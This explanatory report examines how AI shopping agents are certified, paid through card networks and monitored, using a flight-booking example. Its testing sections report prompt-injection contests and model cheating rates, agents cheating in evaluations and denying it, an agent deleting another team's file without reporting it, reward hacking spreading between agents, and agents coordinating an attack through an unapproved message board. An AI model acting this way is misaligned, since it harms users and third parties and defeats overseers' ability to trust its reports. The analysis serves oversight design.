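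If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without an error, its error rate is probably no higher than about 1 in 1,000. An agent that buys a million tickets a year could be within that bound and still get 1,000 of them wrong. Checking the test runs at ten minutes each would take a person 500 hours, so laboratories tend to use another model to check them, and that model also makes mistakes.

The harder problem is that repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. Suppose the laboratory writes 25 booking scenarios and runs each one 120 times. An agent that finds Lisbon's airport once will probably find it the other 119 times, but the laboratory learns nothing about how it handles London, which has six airports. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With 120 repeats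 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 12.9. The 3,000 runs then count as about 230 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 50, and the bound is 6%. If no run fails, the laboratory cannot estimate ρ and has to guess. It would do better to write 3,000 different scenarios.

Attackers make matters worse because they search for inputs that work. If one hidden sentence in 10,000 hijacks the agent, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker needs to find it only once. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests with prepared attacks therefore create a false sense of security. Zou draws on public contests run by Gray Swan, a security start-up, in which people tried to make 50 agents break their rules. They succeeded about once in every 25 chats, and between 15% and 50% of the attacks also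 worked on other models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that "no model came out clean" in a later contest with 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks.

Models have become harder to break. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. But the arithmetic that makes testing expensive also helps attackers. At 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

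Ordinary changes to the websites have a similar effect. The 3,000 runs tested the agent on the websites as they were that month. If the airline adds a pre-ticked box for travel insurance, the laboratory's result may no longer hold, even though the agent has not changed.

Some runs that look clean involve cheating. According to NIST, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations, and built software to search its old transcripts for examples. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that CAISI's British counterpart tested five leading models on hacking tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A laboratory that records only the outcome, such as whether a ticket arrived, would count such runs as successes, so somebody has to examine what the agent did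 during the run.

### What an update does to a certificate

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

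The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Company | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
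| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between OpenAI's two models could easily be chance. The gaps between Google's three models are less likely to be chance, since the worst model cheated nearly eight times as often as the best. A certificate for Google's management would look the same for all three.

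Suppose the flight agent earned its certificate while running on Gemini 4 Neon, and the developer then moves it to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money. The agent keeps its name, registration number and keys, so the airline sees no difference. Gray Swan's scenarios don't include flight purchases, and the developer's own instructions might reduce the cheating. But the differences between models are large enough that the certificate should name the model version and lapse when the developer changes it.

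Developers will object that they update their agents every week and can't pay for 3,000 runs each time. That is a fair objection for small changes, so a certifier could require perhaps 300 varied runs after a routine update and the full set after a change of model. The EU AI Act has a related rule for systems that keep learning after release. They don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and the original assessment covered. AIUC-1's quarterly tests would eventually catch a change of model, but by then an agent that buys 1,000 tickets a day would have bought up to 90,000.

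### Certified agents in groups

The flight agent may start sub-agents, and it will meet agents that belong to other people. Most certificates are based on tests of one agent at a time, and there is now good evidence that such tests poorly predict how a group of agents will behave.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. The test set had 28 sick patients out of 100, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients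 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. The models ranked in almost the reverse order on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, and the other four models lost between 12 and 17 points. A certifier could not have predicted either result from tests of the single agent, and testing the team on one task would have misled them about the other.

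Part of the explanation is that each programming agent looked after its own module, and teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data or to repair the harm they found. These behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements first worked best. A certifier could require that arrangement before certifying a team. However, all the models were Anthropic's and the tasks forced a choice between safety and money, so the size of the gap may be quite different for a team that buys flights.

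Those agents worked for the same client, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one set of scenarios, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a shared meal or trip, and one of them had a particular request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less. A single agent acting for everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of personal agents did. The agent that completed the booking had been sent a message about the request in 94–99% of cases, but the message had reached its working context before checkout in only 47–67%.

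The best remedy was a change to the booking platform. Paliskara and colleagues reran bookings that had failed with Claude Opus 5. With nothing changed, 45.5% of the reruns honoured the request, and 73.1% did when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. A certifier who tested each agent alone would not have found this fault, and the agents' developers could not have fixed it by themselves. Personal agents don't always do worse. In a simulated clinic, teams with better instructions booked urgent patients more reliably than a single agent without those instructions.

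Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So an agent that rarely cheats when working alone, like those at the top of Gray Swan's table, may cheat more often once it sees other agents' work.

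Agents can fail together even without communicating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared people and AI agents choosing between roads after a shared warning about crowding. It reports that 129 of 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes but no agent did, because similar agents kept reacting to the warning in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related case in which identical agents all crowded onto the same option after seeing the same past success. Ten thousand copies of a certified flight agent could likewise all try to book the same €380 fare.

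A certifier can test a fixed team, such as one flight agent with up to ten sub-agents on a named model, but not every combination of unrelated agents that might meet. Twenty agent products form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and more if each version is counted separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that agents from different organisations need controls in the framework they share, because an agent that limits its use of a common resource loses out to others that don't. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, describe practice for multi-agent systems as still an area of research. For now, a certificate for a single agent should not count as evidence about groups of agents.

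### Who pays the assessor

In all four schemes, the applicant pays for the assessment. A strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one, and a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, tested whether certified websites were more trustworthy than others. He checked which of more than 500,000 websites popular with customers of a large internet provider carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe. He then compared the results with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited sites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their mailing lists to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

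Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. Dubious sites gain much more from a seal than famous shops, which customers already trust, so they will be the keenest to apply if the certifier hardly checks. His data can't prove that this was the cause, and spam is not quite the same as the privacy practices TRUSTe certified. But sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a stricter competitor, were slightly safer than average, which fits his explanation. In 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 after the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised.

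Agent certification has some of the same weaknesses. AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests. It sensibly bars auditors from preparing the companies they audit, but its own staff help applicants prepare. Smaller schemes require even more trust. Future Proof Intelligence (2026) publishes a certificate called Agent Certified and also runs a website for businesses that want to insure their agents. Its scoring rules are public, and it states that it is neither an accredited certifier nor a notified body. A booking site's software would miss that disclaimer if it checked only for a badge.

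Outside accreditation is the usual remedy. A national accreditation body can inspect an ISO certifier and withdraw its accreditation, but no such body oversees AIUC's certification for AIUC-1. Accreditors mostly check a certifier's procedures and staff, however, so a certifier could satisfy them and still apply a weak test.

Random re-tests have better evidence behind them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tried another arrangement in an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half of the factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory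 complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so these results can't be attributed to the re-tests alone. Agents would be easier to re-test than factories, because a laboratory can test them remotely while posing as an ordinary customer.

A certificate usually shows only that an agent passed. Publishing every result also reveals which agents failed and which certifiers pass every agent they test. Gray Swan publishes all its results but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the questions are any good, though an accredited auditor could inspect them in confidence.

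Certifiers might also take more care if victims could sue them. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality management. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to test the implants or arrive unannounced, unless it had signs that something was wrong. But a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the scandal broke. If an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier were sued because an agent bought the wrong tickets, it could answer that it had never agreed to test the agent's bookings, so what a certifier promises to check matters as much as whether victims can sue it.

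An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a more immediate reason to want honest tests. If the flight agent buys 100,000 tickets a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, refunds at €390 each come to €39,000 a year, which an insurer can price easily. An attack in which one hidden sentence makes every copy of the agent buy a worthless ticket on the same afternoon is much harder to price, because all the claims arrive together. The insurer will probably cap its cover or exclude such attacks, which leaves it little reason to pay for tests against them.

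## How payment networks admit and check agents

Card networks can enforce rules on agents in a way that certifiers and standards bodies can't. A booking site that breaks Visa's rules can lose the ability to take Visa cards, while ignoring an IETF draft carries no penalty.

This power rests on contracts. The traveller's bank, the issuer, provides the card. The airline's bank, the acquirer, collects the money. Both banks have agreements with the network, and the acquirer passes the network's rules on to the airline in a separate contract. Visa publishes most of the rules for its member institutions and refers merchants to their acquirers for the rest.

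Every payment also passes through the network, so the network can check each purchase against the traveller's limits before any money moves. The network's rules also determine who loses money in a dispute. When a cardholder contests a charge, the issuer can reverse the payment through a chargeback, taking the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. As Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) explains, Visa's monitoring programme generally flags merchants whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5% of their online card sales. Chargeflow has an interest in alarming merchants because it fights chargebacks for them, but Visa set the threshold.

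*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's first rules written for agents to 18 April 2026. The 24 October edition sets duties for agent providers, the companies that offer shopping agents to cardholders, and lets Visa disqualify them. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis from this spring by the law firm FBT Gibbons, found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, because Mastercard sets its conditions through product programmes.

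### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025 to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from other automated traffic. Together with Visa's payment service for agents, it would take the flight purchase through six steps:

1. The agent provider applies to Visa. Visa asks for the company's legal name, website, location and contact address, plus either a tax number or details of its acquirer. The provider then tests its connection with invented data in two separate environments, and needs Visa's approval before each move towards live payments.
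2. The provider registers the agent with the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can check the signatures the agent makes with its private key.
3. The traveller adds a card. Visa issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number for this agent and has nothing to do with the signed permission files that OAuth calls tokens. The traveller approves the instruction "one flight, at most €400" with a passkey, a private key on the traveller's phone that a fingerprint or face scan unlocks.
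4. The agent visits the airline's site and signs its request, using the same web standard as Web Bot Auth. The signature carries a time limit and a value that works only once.
5. The airline's system rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's public key. It refuses a request that has expired or whose one-time value it has seen before.
6. The agent asks Visa for the payment details. Visa checks the agent's signature and the traveller's limits, the agent enters the details at the checkout, and the traveller's bank approves or declines the charge.

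The one-time value in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* stops anyone from reusing a signed request, which the minimum version of Web Bot Auth allows. A thief who copies the request from a server log a minute later cannot use it, provided the airline keeps a list of the values it has accepted.

FBT Gibbons describes three signed parts. The first shows that Visa has approved the agent. The second links the agent to a customer the airline may already know, so the airline could credit the traveller's frequent-flyer account, which it couldn't do with an anonymous browser agent. The third contains a fingerprint of the payment details, so that nobody can swap in a different card.

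A Visa executive told VentureBeat in *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* that agents are vetted for trust and reliability. But Visa's published onboarding steps cover company data, encryption and technical connections, and set no maximum rate of wrong purchases. An airline can conclude from the signature that Visa knows the company behind the agent and could remove it, but not that the agent can reliably book the right dates.

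Visa also admits "agent enablers", intermediaries that hold the Visa identifier and connect several providers' agents through it, so a small developer doesn't have to join directly. A traveller who runs OpenClaw on a laptop would probably skip this process and give the agent the card number. Most airlines would then see an ordinary online card payment, though it might look slightly unusual.

### Mastercard's three signatures

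Mastercard's Agent Pay also starts with registration. A registered agent receives an "agentic token", a substitute card number that ties the agent to one user. The network can identify the agent and user from this number, and a thief who copies it can't simply use it in another agent. Merchants don't need to write new code to recognise registered agents, because the companies that deliver their web pages can do this for them through Web Bot Auth.

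The agentic token says little about what the traveller asked for. In March 2026, Mastercard published a draft specification for that purpose, which it had developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* uses a chain of signed credentials as evidence that an agent stayed within the limits a person set. The chain has three layers:

- The card issuer signs a credential that links the traveller to the traveller's public key.
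- The traveller signs the instruction with the matching private key. If the agent is to buy on its own later, the instruction also names the agent's public key.
- The agent signs the actual purchase with its own private key.

Anyone who trusts the issuer can check the chain of signatures in order. The issuer signs the traveller's key, the traveller signs the agent's key and the limits, and the agent signs the order. If the instruction allows €400 and the order is for €410, anyone checking can see the mismatch without asking the traveller. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells participating merchants to test their systems against all three layers.

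The format also lets the traveller hide parts of the instruction. Each signed credential can hold fingerprints of its fields instead of the fields themselves. To reveal a travel date, the holder sends the date and a random number, and the airline checks that together they produce the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were made from the date alone, anybody could find the date by trying all 365. According to an article published by the FIDO Alliance, the merchant, the issuer and whoever handles a dispute each get only what they need, and none of them sees the full record. This protects the traveller's privacy, but each party can check only the fields it receives, so a bank that sees the price and not the date can't notice a wrong date.

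Pico (2026), writing for a small company with a product to sell, points to the specification's own statement that it proves authorisation but not that the agent can be trusted. Tokens and Visa's signatures have the same limit.

### Proof that a person agreed

Banks already check that a person is behind an online payment, but these checks can fail when the buyer is an agent. The 3-D Secure system sends the issuer up to 150 pieces of information about the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent running in a data centre doesn't type or scroll like a person, so the bank's software flags the payment and asks for a code or a fingerprint. FBT Gibbons notes that the agent has no phone or fingerprint, so the payment times out. European law requires strong authentication for many online payments, and Suresh, who runs the agent business at the payment processor Worldpay, warns in *Agentic commerce liability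 is still being written* that the rules as written can stop an agent's purchase altogether.

The remedy is to collect the person's consent earlier and send it with the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced on 16 September 2025, does this with mandates, which are signed statements of what a person has agreed to. In earlier accounts, an intent mandate covers the shopper's instructions and a cart mandate covers the chosen goods. In Chargeflow's more recent description, a checkout mandate records the purchase and the consent to it, and a payment mandate approves a specific amount.

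The agent can show the finished order to a traveller who is awake and get a signature on that exact flight and price. If the traveller is asleep, the agent has only the limits signed the evening before and has to fill in the rest. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, treats AP2 as the layer that sets out who may do what for whom, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it.

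Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance as starting points for common specifications. In April 2026, FIDO announced that members from Mastercard and Visa would chair its group on payments. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, which works on how agents authenticate and how users delegate authority to them. FIDO's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists phishing-resistant consent among the aims. A passkey's private key stays under the traveller's control and works only for the genuine site, so a fake page can't collect an approval and use it elsewhere.

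A passkey proves that somebody who could unlock the traveller's phone approved a particular request. It can't prove that they read it.

Mandates, like tokens, can fail to keep an agent's total spending within a limit. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries and exceeds the limit with its fourth purchase, even though each purchase on its own fits the mandate.

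EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications behind chip cards, published a draft framework on 1 September. It would create shared "Intent Services" where the parties to a payment could register the traveller's instruction, look it up and track which parts of it remain to be carried out. That would stop two sub-agents from each buying the one flight the traveller wanted, as long as the parties checked the same record before each payment went through. The detailed specifications are still to come, and comments on the draft closed on 30 September.

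### A €380 ticket for the wrong date

Suppose the traveller wants to fly from Vienna to Lisbon on 14 May, and the agent buys a non-refundable €380 ticket for 15 May. Every signature is valid, and the price is within the limit. The traveller can't use the EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases, because it doesn't cover air travel.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
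| The agent's signed request | An approved agent sent this order to this airline | Whether the traveller wanted that date |
| The payment token | Which agent is paying, and with whose card | What the payment is for |
| The passkey approval | Someone who could unlock the traveller's phone approved the instruction | Whether they read it properly |
| The traveller's signed mandate | The limits the traveller set | Anything the traveller didn't put in it |
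| The agent's signed purchase | The agent ordered a seat for 15 May | Why it chose that day |
| The airline's confirmation | The airline sold the seat that the agent ordered | Whether the agent should have ordered it |

If the signed mandate includes the traveller's date, 14 May, anyone who sees the mandate and the order can tell that the agent exceeded its authority. If the traveller gave the date only in the chat, and the mandate specifies only "one flight to Lisbon, at most €400", the signed records agree with each other and the only evidence of the mistake is in the agent provider's logs.

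The airline is better placed than the bank to catch the error before the sale, because the bank normally sees the amount and the merchant in a card payment but not the day of travel. In April 2026, American Express was still developing a specification for merchants to share the contents of the shopping basket, which could help American Express with its own checks.

### Who loses the money

The traveller could tell the bank that the payment was unauthorised. That would be true if a thief had bought the ticket, but the traveller sent this agent and gave it the means to pay. When a thief does buy a ticket, the networks have fairly clear rules on who bears the loss. The issuer typically bears it if the payment went through an agent programme with a payment token, and the airline usually bears it if someone entered the card number at an ordinary checkout without 3-D Secure.

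Visa's October rules make the traveller's claim harder still. According to Chargeflow, the cardholder is responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The wrong date would then be treated much like a mistake the traveller made on the airline's calendar. Another rule in the same section lets an agent buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. A provider whose agent ignored a signed date has broken that rule and could lose its place in the programme, but no published rule requires it to repay the €380.

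The traveller could instead accept that the agent bought the ticket but complain that it was the wrong one. Chargeflow puts this loss on the merchant unless the merchant can show that the order matched its listing and the mandate. If the mandate gives no date, an airline with a copy of it has a good defence, because it sold what the agent ordered. Suresh agrees that merchants can often win such cases, but fighting each one costs money, and without a signed record, issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

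| What happened | Who probably bears the €380 |
|---|---|
| A thief paid through a network's agent programme | The card issuer |
| A thief entered the card number at an ordinary checkout | The airline |
| The agent chose 15 May, and the mandate gave no date | The traveller, if the airline kept good records |
| The agent chose 15 May, and the airline had a mandate for 14 May | Unsettled, though the airline has a weak defence |
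| The agent chose 15 May, and the airline never received the mandate for 14 May | Unsettled; the traveller may have a claim against the agent provider |

The agent provider is missing from the first four rows, although it could have prevented the mistake. Network rules give it no share of a chargeback. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, its new payment feature, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. A large airline can negotiate a contract that makes the provider pay for its agent's errors. Goodwin, another law firm, doubts in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that small merchants have the bargaining power to do the same.

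American law doesn't offer the traveller much more. Goodwin explains that under federal debit payment rules, a consumer who gives an agent the means to pay has presumably authorised its purchases, even those outside the consumer's instructions. Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. That gives a disappointed buyer a reason to describe a poor choice as a failed delivery, and the merchant usually ends up paying.

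European law makes banks refund payments that the customer never authorised, but consent to "one flight, at most €400" may or may not cover a flight that an agent books for the wrong day. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, sees the core issue as deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, whether the agent hallucinated or went too far in pursuing its goal. In July 2026 the British government asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability were still suitable, according to Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future-proof framework for payments* (2026). The consultation closed on 6 October, and the government had not published a response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

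American Express has made the most generous promise. On 14 April, it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the cardholder authorised a registered agent and the agent sent the cardholder's authenticated intent. *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as something the company will offer "in the future". American Express often issues the card and signs up the merchant itself, so it can make such a promise without persuading thousands of banks. It hasn't said whether merchants will pay for any of this protection.

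### Where the rules run out

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reviewed the public guides of Visa and Mastercard for its newsletter *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. It found no dispute code for an agent that misunderstood its instructions and no field for the contents of a mandate. The traveller has to file the complaint under a category meant for fraud or faulty goods. Visa also doesn't explain how an issuer should weigh the new rule on cardholder responsibility when deciding such a complaint.

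Records may also disappear too soon. Visa requires an order confirmation to stay available for at least 120 days. If the agent bought the ticket on 1 January, that period would end on 1 May, two weeks before the traveller planned to leave.

Better records wouldn't settle every case. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never said that the connection had to be possible to make, because people don't normally need to tell a travel agent that. A mandate can't list everything a sensible person would assume, and courts will have to decide how much of that the agent should have known.

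A conflict between two signed records is much easier to resolve. If the mandate is for 14 May and the agent signed an order for 15 May, the network could make the agent provider reimburse the traveller without having to work out what anybody meant. Providers would respond by asking for approval more often. ChatGPT Wallet already requires approval for every purchase, and again if a key detail changes. If the traveller approves a screen that shows 15 May, the traveller becomes responsible for the error. Requiring approval also means the agent can no longer buy while the traveller is asleep, though some travellers would still prefer that to losing €380.

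Merchants have their own reason to want clearer rules, because disputes over agents' purchases count towards the 1.5% threshold like any others. As an invented example, suppose 0.6% of an airline's ordinary orders and 6% of its orders from agents end in a dispute. If agents place a share s of the orders, the overall rate is 0.6% + 5.4% × s, which reaches 1.5% when s is one sixth. Chargeflow knows of no public figure for agents' dispute rate, but an airline that fears a similarly high one might block all agents, even approved ones.

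### What the networks say about adoption

The most specific figures come from the networks themselves. On 2 July, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases in Europe with cards from more than 30 issuers. It named 31 issuers, including Barclays, BBVA and Revolut, and four merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com. It didn't say how many purchases the agents had made. The head of lastminute.com called the work a pilot in its "early days".

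At the end of April, Visa (2026) also claimed over 50 partners for its preparation programme in Asia Pacific, but that phase was for banks to test agents' payments in a controlled setting. In March, Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

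Outsiders were less enthusiastic. In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited despite strong investor interest, and EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man* forecast that major volumes were still years away. Adoption may now be speeding up. On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, starting with US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. The networks have shown that the payments work, but their long list of partners doesn't show that many people buy this way.

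### Private companies at the gate

In June, Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants that it has verified. Forkast argued that such tools turn Visa from a passive settlement utility into an active gatekeeper. An unapproved agent can still try to pay with an ordinary card number, and merchants may accept the payment. But if approved agents come with better protection against fraud losses, many merchants will eventually stop accepting the others. A developer whom Visa rejects could then lose most of the market without having broken any law.

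A developer who is refused admission might not find out exactly why. Visa's public rulebook leaves out proprietary and competitive information and some security details. The networks have good reason to keep fraud checks secret, since criminals would read them too, but that doesn't justify withholding the general standards for admission or the reasons for a refusal. The networks also sell services to the agents and merchants they check, and their members chair the FIDO group that writes the payment specifications. FBT Gibbons expects the networks' conditions to draw antitrust scrutiny.

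*From bot to buyer* argues for Visa's protocol mostly on the basis of scale. It says more than 175 million merchant locations take Visa cards and can't build a custom connection for every AI company. It presents the protocol as open, based on existing web standards, and easier to add than rival designs that need new programming.

The argument from scale is a strong case for a common format but a weaker one for leaving admission to Visa, because many organisations could approve agents that all sign their requests in the same way. Visa could answer that someone has to deal with the losses from wrong approvals, and that the networks already have contracts for this. For the €380 ticket, though, those contracts leave out the agent provider.

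An agent can also avoid the card networks by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website responds to a request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the money arrives at once. No issuer can reverse the payment. FBT Gibbons notes that many stablecoin companies can freeze funds but mostly do so when a court or the police ask, so this power is unlikely to help a buyer who ends up with a ticket for the wrong day.

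This matters less for small purchases, such as a fraction of a cent for a page of data, where a dispute would cost more than the loss. With a plane ticket, the traveller would give up a lot of protection to save the airline a card fee. When Visa launched its protocol, it said it was working with Coinbase to make the two systems compatible, so an airline may one day recognise an approved agent even when the agent pays in stablecoins. The traveller still wouldn't have a chargeback, and Visa still couldn't stop the payment. If Visa disqualified the provider, the agent could no longer use the traveller's card through Visa's programme, but it could keep spending any stablecoins it held until somebody took away its keys.

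## Monitoring agents and withdrawing their credentials

Someone has to notice that something is wrong before an agent's credentials can be withdrawn. Suppose a malicious web page hijacks the flight agent, which then uses its valid credentials to reserve seats that nobody will pay for, three on each of 500 travel websites. Each site's operator sees three abandoned reservations, which an indecisive customer might also leave. The pattern is obvious only to someone who can see the agent's activity across many sites.

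### Who can see what

After sites admit an agent, its overseers can monitor its actions, its tool calls, the authority it gives to sub-agents, and complaints about it, but no single company sees all of this.

| Party | What it can monitor | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The traveller's instructions, the agent's tool calls and the sub-agents it starts | What happens inside the airline's systems, and what other deployers' agents do |
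| Model maker | The text that goes to and from its model, including requests to use tools | Whether the airline issued the ticket, and any step that runs on another company's model |
| Identity provider | Which agents ask for tokens, and for which sites | What the agents do with the tokens |
| Booking site | Requests, orders and complaints on its own site | The traveller's instructions, and the agent's visits to other sites |
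| Payment network | Amounts, merchants and disputes | The date of travel, and anything the agent does without paying |
| Regulator | Complaints, incident reports and any logs it has the power to demand | Most of what happens while it is happening |

Suppose a traveller's agent makes 1,500 reservations across 500 sites. The deployer is best placed to notice, but if the traveller runs OpenClaw on a laptop, the deployer is the traveller, who may be asleep. The model maker could also notice, unless the agent uses an open-weight model. The sites could share information, but many of them are competitors, and privacy law limits what they may share about customers. Complaints also fail to reach the right party when a site can trace the reservations only to a hosting company.

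Even a deployer that records everything its agents do has to monitor them as a group. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) used an unapproved message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026).

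A register would have correctly listed OpenAI as the owner of all these agents, but it would not have shown that they were working together. Checking agents one at a time could easily miss this too, because many agents normally read and post messages. A monitor has to compare agents, for instance by checking whether hundreds of them have started contacting the same address. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different deployers, probably nobody could have made that comparison.

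### A record of one purchase

Most computer systems already keep logs, but each log covers one system. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example close to the traveller's. A user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. With separate logs, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

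Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. In their design, each party records its own part under a shared trace number. The user's software records instructions and approvals, the agents record their actions and any authority they pass on, and the airline records what it received. Another type of record covers changes in permission, including withdrawal, so an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

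The table applies their sample record of an action to the flight purchase. The field names are placeholders until somebody agrees on a standard.

| Field | In the flight example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | act-456 | Lets other records refer to this one |
| trace_id | trace-abc | Appears on every record that stems from the traveller's instruction |
| parent_id | int-001 | Points to the record of the instruction itself |
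| timestamp | 03:12 on 14 January | Puts the records in order |
| actor | The flight agent's identifier | Shows who acted |
| on_behalf_of | The traveller's account number | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| action | Order one ticket from the airline | Gives the kind of action, its target and the operation |
| delegation_chain | Traveller, flight agent | Lists everyone who passed authority along |
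| authorization | One ticket, at most €400, until 18:00 | Shows the permission in force at that moment |

With records like this from all three agents, an auditor can follow the parent numbers back from the business-class ticket until the word "cheap" appears. The agent that dropped the word probably caused the mistake. The sample has no field for the price or the model version. A purchase record would need both, and the version matters because an agent can behave differently after an update.

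A deployer that fears a lawsuit has a motive to edit its records. One way to expose edits is to make each record's fingerprint depend on the one before it, using a hash function H:

- h₁ = H(record 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, record 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, record 3)

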